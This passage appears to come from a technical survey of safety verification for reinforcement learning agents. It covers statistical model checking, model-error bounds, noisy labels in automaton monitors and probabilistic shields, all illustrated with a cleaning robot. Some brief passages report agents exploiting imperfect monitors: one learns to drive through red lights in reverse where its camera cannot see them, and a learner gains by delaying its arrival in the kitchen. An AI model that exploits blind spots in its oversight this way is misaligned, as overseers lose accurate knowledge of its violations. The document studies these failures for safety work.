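Safety thus has the same obstacle, a transition too rare to observe, and the same remedy, a lower bound p_min on the probability of any possible transition. With p_min = 0.1, a possible outcome of a pair has less than a 1% chance of staying unseen for 44 visits to that pair. Kueffner and colleagues give a general test in which no other outcome is possible once the lower confidence bounds on the observed outcomes add up to at least 1 − p_min. If every pair the policy can reach passes this test and none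 is violated, the risk is 0 at the chosen confidence.

The robot enters the dirty room in one run out of ten, so 44 visits take about 440 runs. If p_min is 0.001, the check requires 4,603 visits, or about 46,000 runs.

For policies with some risk, *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) describes how to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of ever reaching a set of states. The method also needs p_min, and often gives fairly precise bounds within minutes. An earlier method with the same kind of guarantee would have taken longer than the age of the universe on a chain of 12 states.

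Knowing p_min, a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, has been called a light assumption because chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates and a program can read the smallest probability from a model's source code. It is a strong assumption for a physical robot, because asserting that no possible event has a probability below 0.001 rules out in advance the accidents that the test was most likely to miss.

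### How errors in an estimated model add up

Instead of testing one policy, a program can use the samples to estimate a model and then apply the methods for known models to it. The error in the result grows with the horizon H and with η, which now stands for the largest total variation error over all states and actions. A comparison of paired runs shows how fast:

1. Run the true and the estimated environment side by side from the same state with the same policy, and let them share their random draws as far as the two distributions overlap. They then move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − η.
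2. After H steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − η)ᴴ.
3. The automaton reads the same labels as long as they are together, so only runs that have separated can differ in their verdict.

The probability of a violation within H steps therefore differs by at most 1 − (1 − η)ᴴ, which is at most H × η. Over 20 steps, η ≤ 0.01/20 = 0.0005 keeps this difference to at most 0.01.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove that the error is at most 1 − (1 − η)ᴴ for any event about the first H steps, and that no smaller bound holds in general. For the robot that waits in the hall, the error equals this bound if the model treats waiting as harmless but the real robot rolls into the kitchen with probability η per step.

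The same reasoning improves the simulation lemma, an older result for discounted values. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that its usual proof lets the two models differ by more than the total probability. For γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, the old bound on the error in the discounted risk is 1.98, which is no restriction because the risk lies between 0 and 1. Their bound is 0.66, and they construct a pair of models that attains it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees must come from how a program trains its model, since the analysis cannot be tightened further.

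The error in a particular environment is often much smaller than the bound. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) explains that such bounds assume the largest possible error at every step, even for runs that have already reached the goal. If the true probabilities for "short" and "rush" are 0.1005 and 0.2005 instead of 0.1 and 0.2, the robot's risk changes by 0.00015, far less than the 0.01 that the bound allows over 20 steps.

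Estimating a model this accurately takes many samples. With the standard Hoeffding interval, an error of at most 0.0005 at 95% confidence takes about 7.4 million samples for a single action with two outcomes. At the same confidence, 299 clean runs of 20 steps, fewer than 6,000 steps in total, bound the risk of one policy by 1%. The extra samples are worthwhile only if the program will use the model for many policies or to search for a better one.

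### Sampling rare violations more often

Most runs of a fairly safe policy never come near a violation, so they give the tester little information. If the tester can adjust the simulator's probabilities, importance sampling can make dangerous outcomes more frequent and then weight the runs to correct for the change. For the robot that takes "short" and then "rush", the simulator could send it to the dirty room with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, and from there to the kitchen with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. A quarter of the runs then break the rule, and each counts as (0.1/0.5) × (0.2/0.5) = 0.08 of a violation, so the average is still 0.02. The tester needs about one sixteenth as many runs for the same accuracy.

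The correction requires the original probabilities, so it does not work on a real robot in an unknown building. Changing the wrong outcomes can also make some other route to a violation rarer. If the tester then sees no run that takes that route, the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error.

Another method, splitting, starts runs from an intermediate point. It needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, but not the transition probabilities. Runs can start from q1, since the robot must enter q1 before it can break its rule. If 299 runs from (dirty room, q1) contain no violation, the risk from there is bounded by 1%. If the robot is also known to visit the dirty room in at most 12% of runs, its overall risk is at most 0.12%. Direct sampling would need 2,495 runs without a violation for the same bound. The saved state must include the automaton state, or the robot will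 start in the dirty room with no record of what it did earlier.

### When deployment differs from the test

These bounds assume that the robot will work in the environment where the tester ran it. If the robot moves to a slightly different environment, the model-error bound limits the effect on the risk. For example, if 299 clean runs of 20 steps bound the risk by 1%, and every transition distribution in a new building is within 0.0005 of its counterpart in the old one, the risk in the new building is at most 2%. But the tester cannot learn from runs in the old building how different the new one is. If "short" leads to the dirty room with probability 0.3 in the new building instead of 0.1, the risk of taking "short" and then "rush" triples to 0.06.

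A tester who expects the buildings to vary can sample them too. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) treats the unknown features of an environment as parameters drawn from a stated distribution, and approximates the probability of interest as a function of those parameters. If the tester estimates individual values of that probability by simulation, the simulation's margin of error adds to the approximation's.

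Running the robot once in each of 299 randomly chosen buildings gives a weaker guarantee. If no run breaks the rule, the *average* risk across all such buildings is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. One building in a hundred could still have a floor plan in which the robot breaks the rule every time.

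## When labels or the automaton are uncertain

A test that counts violations depends on the automaton reading the right labels. On a real robot, the labels come from cameras and other sensors, which produce errors. The rule may be uncertain too, for instance if a program inferred it from recordings or other observations of people working.

### Three things called stochastic

The word "stochastic" covers three situations in this literature:

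- *Random labels.* The automaton is deterministic, but the label it receives in a given state varies. A dirt sensor might miss the dirt on one visit in twenty.
- *Random transitions.* The label is certain, but the automaton's next state is a matter of chance. Washing might fail to clean the robot one time in twenty.
- *An unknown automaton.* The rule is fixed, but the designer has only an estimate of it, learned from data.

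Omi and colleagues call their automaton a "stochastic safeguard", although its transition function is deterministic and only the labels are random.

The distinction affects what counts as a violation. If washing fails, the robot is still dirty, and entering the kitchen breaks the rule. If the sensor misses the dirt, the robot is also dirty, but the automaton's state doesn't reflect it. When the automaton's transitions are random, the product's transition probability is P(s′ | s, a) times the probability that the automaton moves from q to q′ on the label of s′. If washing fails one time in twenty, the policy that takes "short", then "back" and "long" if it lands in the dirty room, has a true risk of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

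### The product with a label distribution

Omi and colleagues give each state s a distribution Λ(s, ·) over labels, where Λ(s, l) is the probability that the agent assigns label l to s. In each step the environment moves to s′, the program draws a label l from Λ(s′, ·), and the automaton moves to δ(q, l). That description is correct. Their formula for finite models, however, gives the probability of reaching (s′, q′) as P(s′ | s, a) · Λ(s′, l), with a single label l for which δ(q, l) = q′. Several labels may lead to the same q′, so the formula needs a sum:

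P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) · Σ Λ(s′, l), over all labels l with δ(q, l) = q′.

Suppose the sensor reports {d} in the dirty room with probability 0.95 and ∅ with probability 0.05. If the automaton is already in q1, both labels leave it there, so the action "short" leads from (hall, q1) to (dirty room, q1) with probability 0.1 × (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.1. The printed formula gives 0.095 or 0.005, depending on the label chosen, and the probabilities for "short" then add up to 0.995 or 0.905. This error occurs in a program that builds the table from the formula, but not in one that samples labels one at a time. The initial pair also becomes random, because the automaton reads a random label in s₀.

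Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, model a car and a pedestrian. They take the label probabilities from a confusion matrix, which records how often a classifier assigns each class to objects of each true class. To get the probability that the car moves from one state to another, they add up the probabilities of all classifications that make its controller choose that move.

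Another way to avoid the error is to store the label in the product state. Cai, Xiao and colleagues do this for a "probabilistically labelled MDP" in *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, where each product state contains s, l and q. The dirty room with {d} and the dirty room with ∅ are then separate states, so each transition involves only one label. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) had already applied reinforcement learning to such models with unknown probabilities.

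Unlike Omi and colleagues, Cai and colleagues attribute the random label to a changing environment, which the agent observes correctly. If the dirty room really is clean on one visit in twenty, the automaton reads the true trace and the product gives the true risk. But if the room is always dirty and the sensor sometimes misses it, the same product gives only the probability that the *observed* trace breaks the rule.

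### A violation that the monitor never records

The true risk again depends on both the true automaton state and the state the policy receives. Here the second state comes from a monitor, a copy of the automaton that reads the sensor's labels. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) similarly treats each run of a vision-based system as a pair of trajectories, one true and one estimated.

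Suppose the sensor misses the dirt with probability 0.05 on each visit and makes no other mistakes. In the hall, the robot takes "short" if the monitor is in q0 (clean) and "long" if it is in q1 (dirty). In the dirty room, it always goes back. This policy would have no risk if the labels were perfect.

| Place | True state | Monitor | Action | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | q0 | q0 | short | kitchen (q0, q0) 0.9; dirty room (q1, q1) 0.095; dirty room (q1, q0) 0.005 |
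| Dirty room | q1 | q1 | back | hall (q1, q1) 1 |
| Hall | q1 | q1 | long | wash station (q0, q0) 1 |
| Dirty room | q1 | q0 | back | hall (q1, q0) 1 |
| Hall | q1 | q0 | short | kitchen (q2, q0) 0.9; dirty room (q1, q1) 0.095; dirty room (q1, q0) 0.005 |

In each bracket the true state comes first. The monitor never reaches q2, so the observed probability of a violation is 0. The true automaton reaches q2 when an unwashed robot enters the kitchen with the monitor still in q0. Let x be the probability of this from the hall with true state q1 and monitor q0. The robot enters the kitchen at once with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 it lands in the dirty room, misses the dirt again and returns to the same situation. If the sensor detects the dirt this time, the robot washes. So

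x = 0.9 + 0.005x, which gives x = 0.9/0.995 ≈ 0.9045.

From the start, the robot reaches this situation with probability 0.005, so the true risk is 0.005 × 0.9045 ≈ 0.0045, or about one run in 221.

Training with a penalty from this monitor would never penalize the policy, and a statistical test that counts the violations the monitor reports would pass the policy regardless of the number of runs. A tester needs a more reliable source of labels, such as a person who inspects the rooms. Without one, the tester can still use an upper bound on the true risk, which is the observed risk plus the probability that a run contains at least one wrong label. The bound holds because the two automata can differ only after a labeling error. Here it is 0 + 0.005 = 0.005, which is close to the true risk.

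The robot could also do without the sensor if it knows which room it is in, because it can remember that it visited the dirty room and take "long" whatever the monitor shows. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, prove more generally that if the agent observes the full environment state, access to the true labels does not change the optimal behaviour. Noisy labels limit the best achievable performance only when some of the state is hidden, although a badly designed policy can choose wrong actions because of them in any environment.

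### Misses and false alarms

A false alarm for dirt usually delays the robot. If the sensor wrongly reports dirt at the start of 5% of runs and otherwise works perfectly, the robot washes unnecessarily in those runs. Its average journey rises from 1.3 to 1.335 steps, and its true risk stays at 0. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes the same asymmetry for cars, which may fail to brake when they miss an object and may brake unnecessarily after a false detection.

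But which error is dangerous depends on what the label does in the automaton. A false report of *washing* resets the monitor to q0. If such reports occur on 5% of visits to the hall and the dirt sensor is perfect, a robot that has not washed may take "short", and the true risk is again 0.0045.

A false alarm can also make the monitor record a violation that never happened. In the kitchen, a false report of dirt gives the label {d, k}, which takes the automaton from q0 to q2. If the sensor makes this mistake on 5% of steps, the monitor records a violation within 20 steps in the kitchen with probability 0.64, and eventually with probability 1. A learner penalised by this monitor would gain by delaying its arrival in the kitchen, even though the delay has nothing to do with the rule.

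Badithela and colleagues show that maximising recall, the share of dangerous objects that a classifier detects, is not always the best way to satisfy a specification, although designers of safety-critical systems often do it. In their example, a car must stop for a pedestrian but must not stop when there is none, so extra false alarms can lower the probability that it satisfies all its requirements.

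Labels can go wrong in ways other than being misread. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of damage to a trace and examines which properties are immune to each: repeated labels, lost labels, labels in the wrong order and corrupted labels. The robot's rule is immune to repeated labels, but a countdown is not. Swapping two neighbouring labels can change the verdict on the robot's rule in either direction, since {d} {w} {k} is safe and {w} {d} {k} is a violation. The product formula above covers only corrupted labels. For labels in the wrong order, the product state would also have to include the labels that have not yet arrived.

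### Errors that persist

The calculation of 0.0045 assumes that the sensor's errors are independent across visits. If poor lighting hides the dirt, the sensor will miss it on every visit. An unwashed robot that the monitor shows as clean then keeps taking "short" until it breaks the rule, and the risk from the start rises to 0.005. The increase is small because the robot rarely returns to the dirty room.

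Whether errors are independent matters much more if the designer relies on repeated readings. Suppose the robot takes three readings on each visit and counts the room as dirty if any of them reports dirt. With independent errors, all three miss with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, and the risk falls to about 0.000011. If the lighting causes the errors, the second and third readings add no information and the risk is still 0.005, more than 400 times as high.

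Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a mining robot that must bring gold to a depot. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to a certain cell containing gold. If it digs there twice and treats the digs as independent, its belief rises to 0.51, and after k digs to 1 − 0.7ᵏ. Yet the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so digging again should leave the belief at 0.3. In their experiments, agents that updated beliefs this way dug repeatedly in the same cell. In another task, an agent that had to clean a kitchen often stayed in the foyer, where its belief that the chores were already done kept rising.

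For a moving vehicle, the length of an error matters as well as its frequency. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that a car following another vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short enough. Raising the detection rate above about 75% brought no further improvement. A confusion matrix records how often errors occur but not how long they last. Badithela and colleagues draw a new classification at every step even though the object on the pavement never changes, so in their model a pedestrian missed at one step has a new chance of being detected at the next.

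One remedy is to make the cause of the errors part of the environment state. For the robot, the state could include a hidden fact "dim" that is true in 5% of runs. The sensor always misses the dirt when "dim" is true and never misses it otherwise. The average error rate is unchanged, but the product now gives the correct risk of 0.005. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used a test set of 11,108 samples to estimate the errors of a vision network and put them into a Markov chain. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) built a separate error model for each environment condition, which handles the causes the designer has thought of.

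Assuming independence can also make a system too cautious. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) studied a method that keeps a set of possible states large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability. When errors had a common cause, the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size, though it still contained the true state as often as required. Keeping only a single estimate failed badly under the same errors. The experiment gave the method exact probabilities for each feature, which a real sensor model would not provide.

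### Beliefs about the product state

When the policy cannot see the whole product state, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the policy receives, instead of the state, an observation that depends on it. Li and colleagues prove that learning with a reward machine under noisy labels is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state. Unlike in the product with random labels, the automaton here reads the true labels, and the sensor's reports are observations.

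A program can summarise everything it has observed in a *belief*, a probability for each pair. Let O(o | s′) be the probability of observation o in state s′. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′, q′) = c · O(o | s′) · Σ b(s, q) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s, q) with δ(q, L(s′)) = q′, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot must cross a storeroom that is dirty on one day in ten, and its sensor has a 5% chance of error whether or not there is dirt. If the sensor reports no dirt, the probability that the robot is dirty is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.855) ≈ 0.0058. This exceeds a risk limit of 0.005, so the robot should still wash before it enters the kitchen. A second clear reading with an independent error lowers the probability to about 0.0003, and the robot can go straight in. If the sensor's errors persist from one reading to the next,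 the second reading leaves the probability at 0.0058.

An alarm may also be weak evidence. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a sensor that detects coffee machines in a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain a machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. When it fires, the probability that the cell contains a machine is only 0.65, because so few cells do.

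In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) define the risk of a violation on the true path and consider monitors that see only observations. Their "ideal" monitor reports the average true risk over all paths that could have produced the observations. It has the smallest mean squared error of any such monitor, but it can still be wrong in a particular run. If the transition probabilities are known only as intervals, their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals would give. This estimate is computable in polynomial time, and it never falls below the ideal monitor's estimate if the true model lies within the intervals.

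### What algorithms can guarantee with hidden states

A program can compute the lowest risk that any policy achieves in an ordinary MDP, but no algorithm can do this for POMDPs in general. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether some policy avoids the bad states forever with probability above a threshold α, a question that earlier work had proved undecidable. The difficulty comes from combining an unlimited horizon with a threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The question is decidable for a fixed number of steps, because there are only finitely many histories to consider. Whether some policy has no risk at all is also decidable, because the answer depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities, and there are finitely many sets of possible states.

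Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy exceeds the threshold, some policy with finite memory does too. A program that checked all finite controllers one by one would therefore eventually find a suitable one if one exists, but would otherwise run forever.

Checking a given controller is much easier. The controller and the POMDP together form a finite Markov chain, which a program can check in polynomial time. For example, the robot that follows its faulty monitor is a small controller, and the table of true and monitored states represents the resulting chain.

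The paper's synthesis method uses this difference. A sampling-based planner suggests actions for particular histories, a learning algorithm generalises them into a finite controller, and the model checker Storm computes the controller's probability of safety. If that probability is too low, the traces that break the rule show where to correct the controller. Any controller the method returns has a proved probability of safety in the model. The method is certain to find one only if the planner's own policy meets the threshold and needs only finite memory. If the search runs out of time, the user still doesn't know whether a safe policy exists.

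### Reward machines learned from noisy labels

Li and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the state of a known reward machine. The first uses the most likely label at each step. In a traffic task, an agent using this method learned to drive through red lights in reverse, because its only camera faced forwards and it didn't detect the violation. The second method, which treats errors as independent, failed in the ways described above. The third, a neural network trained to predict the machine's state from the whole history, gave the best results, and an agent using it performed almost as well as one with the true labels. However, the network's training data contained the true machine states, and Li and colleagues warn that it may learn rare transitions poorly. In a safety automaton, the transitions into the rejecting sink should be among the rarest.

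Parac and colleagues also learn the machine itself, with a method called Prob-IRM:

1. For each recorded run, compute the probability of each fact at each step and sample ten possible traces.
2. Search for a small machine that classifies most of these traces correctly. Each trace it gets wrong adds a penalty.
3. Train the policy with a belief over the machine's states. If this belief too often disagrees with how runs actually end, learn a new machine.

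In a grid world where the agent delivers coffee and mail, the method performed about as well as a handcrafted machine. In a harder task with four places to visit in order, it succeeded at a sensor confidence of 0.9 but did worse at 0.8. A method that ignored noise failed on that task at both levels. Sensor confidence here is the probability that a fact is true once the sensor has reported it, and the sensors' accuracy was higher than these values. In the coffee example, where coffee is in two of 108 cells, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time.

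Two features of the method limit its use for safety rules. It assumes that the agent always learns for certain whether a run succeeded or failed, for example from a human supervisor. For the robot, someone would have to notice every time it entered the kitchen unwashed, which is the event that the faulty sensor hides. The search may also leave some traces unexplained, so it can treat a rare but real violation as noise. To reduce the risk of losing rare behaviour, Parac and colleagues add examples generated from the previous machine, but these help only if that machine already contained the rule.

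### Automata learned from demonstrations

When the rule is unknown but the same in every run, the uncertainty does not average out over many runs. Suppose a designer is 90% sure of the robot's usual rule but thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot must wash *twice* after the dirty room. The wash station leads only to the kitchen, so a robot that visits the dirty room cannot satisfy the stricter rule. The policy with "short", "back" and "long" has a risk of 0 under the usual rule and 0.1 under the stricter one, an average of 0.01. If each run had an independent risk of 0.01, the chance of no violation in 100 runs would be 37%. Here it is 90%, because the policy never violates the usual rule but would almost certainly violate the stricter one at least once in 100 runs. The designer can see this difference by checking the policy in a separate product for each candidate rule. Always taking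 "long" is safe under both rules but adds 0.7 steps on average.

Demonstrations may not show which rule is right. If the people demonstrating the task never pass through the dirty room, their traces fit both rules, and they also fit an automaton that accepts everything. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025), the designer therefore supplies the safety rule, and the program learns the rest of the task from demonstrations by merging similar automaton states. It enforces the safety rule throughout the merging, so the final automaton never accepts an unsafe trace. In one example, an underwater vehicle learns to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while following a given rule to avoid coral reefs.

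The result is a "probabilistic deterministic finite automaton", in which each label still leads to exactly one next state. The probabilities describe how often the demonstrators produced each label, and the program uses them to measure preference between ways of doing the task. As printed, the probabilities of the transitions leaving a state add up to 1 without counting the probability of stopping there, so the probabilities of all finite traces can add up to more than 1. In the usual definition, the transition and stopping probabilities at each state add up to 1 together. Neither version gives the probability that a robot will violate the rule, which depends on the policy and the environment as well as on what the demonstrators did.

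## Blocking unsafe actions while the policy runs

A program that tracks the automaton during deployment cannot prevent a violation by switching the robot off when the automaton reaches a rejecting sink, because by then the robot is already in the kitchen and unwashed. Blocking every action that might lead directly to a violated pair is not enough either. This would stop an unwashed robot from taking "short" in the hall or "rush" in the dirty room, but it would still allow "slide", which leads to the chute rather than the kitchen. The only action available in the chute leads to a violation.

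A shield uses the minimum risks computed from the product to block unsafe actions. An action's risk is the average of the minimum risks of the pairs it can lead to. Before an action runs, the shield looks up this risk and blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two designs. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy choose first and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

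### The robot's zero-risk shield

With a limit of 0, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the robot in the zero-risk region.

| Pair | Allowed | Blocked (risk) |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, q0) | short, long, slide | none |
| (dirty room, q1) | back | rush (0.2), slide (1) |
| (hall, q1) | long | short (0.9), slide (1) |
| (wash station, q0) | only one | none |
| (chute, q0) | only one | none |
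| (kitchen, q0) | only one | none |

The shield blocks 4 of the 12 actions in the region. Any policy that runs behind it has a risk of 0, because no allowed action can lead out of the region. The shield never interferes with a policy that already has a risk of 0, because such a policy never takes a blocked action in any pair it can reach.

These two properties also make a shield useful during training. The shield stops an unwashed robot from sliding, no matter how much a parcel in the chute is worth. The robot also does not have to break the rule to learn that it should not.

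The shield needs the correct automaton state. With the dirt sensor that misses 5% of the time, the risk of about 0.0045 remains.

### From absolute safety to limited risk

Rieder and colleagues trace shields to work on reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shields guarantee that the agent never breaks a safety rule written in LTL, if the model contains every transition that matters for safety. The robot's zero-risk shield is of this kind, and the graph search alone can compute it without using the probabilities.

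*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a guarantee is often too conservative. If someone locks the door from the dirty room to the hall, the minimum risk in the dirty room rises to 0.2, and the risk of "short" from the start rises to 0.02. A zero-risk shield then blocks "short", and every journey takes two steps.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that permit some risk. In experiments with the game PAC-MAN and with service robots, the shielded learners needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes. Tappler and colleagues describe the shield as blocking an action if its probability of staying safe is less than λ times the best available probability. With λ = 0.8, the robot may take "rush" in the dirty room, since the action's probability of staying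 safe is 0.8, which is not less than 0.8 × 1. The best action always passes this test, so the robot always has at least one action available. Rieder and colleagues instead use a fixed limit on risk, and when every action exceeds it, their shield allows only the safest one.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) use a similar-looking test that has a very different effect. They define the relative limit using the probability of a violation, so an action passes if its risk times δ is at most the minimum risk. In the zero-risk region the minimum is 0, so no positive δ allows "rush". They also test a limit on the difference between an action's risk and the minimum risk.

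Some shields start without a model. Tappler and colleagues learn a model from the agent's runs and rebuild the shield at intervals. Their first shield allows every action, so the agent must make some mistakes before the shield can start preventing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) assigns each action a probability of being safe instead of classing it as allowed or blocked, and the calculation can account for noisy sensors.

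### Why the limits must add up

If a risk of exactly 0.2 is allowed, a limit of 0.2 per action adds only one action to those the zero-risk shield permits, "rush" in the dirty room. A robot that takes "short" and then "rush" has a risk of only 0.02 on a single journey. But if it returns from the kitchen to the hall and starts again, its risk over 100 journeys is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, although no single action exceeds the limit.

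A limit on the whole run follows from limits on single steps only if those limits have a small enough sum:

1. Let x be the minimum risk of the current pair. If the robot takes the safest action, the average value of x stays the same.
2. If the shield lets through another action with a risk of at most εₜ at step t, the average value of x rises by at most εₜ.
3. In a violated pair x is 1, so the probability that the robot has broken the rule by a given step is at most the average value of x at that step.

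The total risk is therefore at most the minimum risk at the start plus ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … . With a constant limit of 0.2, this bound reaches 1 after five steps. For runs without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε/((t + 1)²π²), which adds up to ε. If ε is 0.05, the limits begin with 0.030, 0.0076 and 0.0034. By step 100 the limit is about 0.000003, so a robot that runs for a long time eventually has nearly a zero-risk shield.

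Adding up the limits also overstates the risk. The policy with "short" and "rush" has a total risk of 0.02, but the shield must count the full 0.2 for the step in the dirty room because it doesn't weight that risk by the one-in-ten chance of getting there.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield cannot always enforce a risk limit without interfering with acceptable policies. In their example, the run enters one of two states, and in each the agent can choose an action that leads to a violation. The permitted risk is 0.5. If the two states are equally likely, a policy that chooses the bad action in only one of them is acceptable. A shield that never interferes with acceptable policies must therefore allow the bad action in both states. But it then also allows a policy that chooses the bad action in both, which is certain to cause a violation. The shield can't distinguish these policies because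 its decisions depend only on the path the run has taken, not on what the policy would have done on the other path.

They therefore compare shields that make different assumptions about the unseen paths. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and gives a weaker guarantee. In the experiments, it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They also use records of past runs to build safe shields that permit more actions, but this can require many records.

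### ProbShield: dividing the risk in advance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent state beforehand how it will divide its risk. Their method, known as ProbShield, adds a number to each state, the highest risk the agent may still take from there. The number starts at the limit p for the whole run. With each action, the agent also assigns a number to every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

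- The average of the new numbers, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most the current number.
- No state receives less than its minimum risk.

The number works like the certificates used to check a fixed policy. Its expected value never rises, and it equals 1 in every violated state, so the probability of a violation is at most p. This bound holds for every memoryless policy on the extended states, both during and after training.

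For p = 0.02, the robot can take "short" and assign 0 to the kitchen and 0.2 to the dirty room, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. It may then take "rush" in the dirty room. For p = 0.01, it assigns 0.1 to the dirty room, where it may choose "rush" or "back" with equal probability. This is the randomised policy that takes 1.24 steps on average.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need minimum risks that are exact or slightly too high, so they use interval iteration or a similar method instead of ordinary value iteration. They also prove that the best policy behind the shield approaches the best safe policy as these estimates improve. However, the learner faces a larger problem, because it must choose a number for each possible next state as well as an action.

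### RECREG: a backup policy and a budget

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, keeps the original actions and trains two policies on the product. The task policy maximises reward, and the backup policy minimises the probability of a violation. At step t, the task policy proposes an action. If the risk of taking that action and then following the backup policy is below εₜ, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

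The backup policy learns from a cost of 1 for each step in a violated pair, with discounting only after the violation. Every violating run then has the same total cost, whether it breaks the rule at step 1 or step 1,000, so there is no incentive to delay a violation. In the variant of the locked dirty room with a long chute and a risk of 0.5 for "rush" (usually 0.2), the robot learned to slide under a discounted penalty. With the backup policy's cost and γ = 0.9, "rush" has an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and "slide" has a cost of 10, so the backup policy chooses "rush".

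RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they obtain the risk of a proposed action:

- *Exact*: the transition probabilities are known, and the program computes the risks before training.
- *Model-based*: the program estimates the probabilities from counts and computes the risk over the next H steps.
- *Model-free*: the program learns the H-step risk directly, without a model.

The last two modes assume that any action whose risk is too high over the whole run also has too high a risk within H steps. This assumption is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time. It fails at practical horizons for the unwashed robot with a one-in-a-million chance per step of rolling into the kitchen, because the robot's total risk reaches 0.01 only after about 10,050 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli used horizons of 2 to 20 steps in their small environments.

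The paper's main theorem states that the total risk is at most ε if the step limits add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε. The proof counts the risk from task actions but omits the risk the backup policy has already taken. Consider a two-step run with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 0.025 per step. In the first step, even the safest action breaks the rule with probability 0.04, so the backup policy acts. If the robot is still safe after that step, the shield allows a task action with a risk of 0.02. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0592, which exceeds 0.05. The theorem holds if the step limits add up to at most ε minus the backup policy's starting risk. For the robot in its original building, that starting risk is 0, so the limits can still add up to ε.

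The rule that RECREG uses in practice to update its budget is a larger concern. Goodall and Belardinelli found that using the same limit at every step was too cautious, so they subtract only the *immediate* probability of a violation from the budget and rescale the rest for the runs that survive. An action that causes a violation several steps later therefore uses none of the budget when the robot takes it.

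In the locked building, for example, the shield with a budget of 0.04 allows "short", which has a risk of 0.02. The immediate probability of a violation is 0, so a robot that reaches the kitchen still has its full budget and can take "short" again on the next journey. Even if the robot stops taking "short" after its first visit to the dirty room, its risk is 0.13 after ten journeys and approaches 0.2. ProbShield would assign 0.2 to the dirty room and only (0.04 − 0.02)/0.9 ≈ 0.022 to the kitchen, which is enough for a second "short" but not a third.

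### How much data the model-based guarantee needs

The model-based mode relies on the bound that limits the error over H steps to H times the error per step. To make the estimated model accurate enough, the program must visit each environment state and action on the order of

(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

times, where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk and δ the probability that the estimate fails. For 100 states, 4 actions, H = 20 and ε′ = δ = 0.01, this is 2,000² × 100 × 10.6, or about 4 billion visits per state-action pair, up to a constant factor. The explicit bound in the proof is lower, about 640 million. Even so, the 400 pairs together need some 256 billion steps. At 1,000 steps per second, roughly the speed the paper reports for this mode in an environment with 400 states, that would take eight years.

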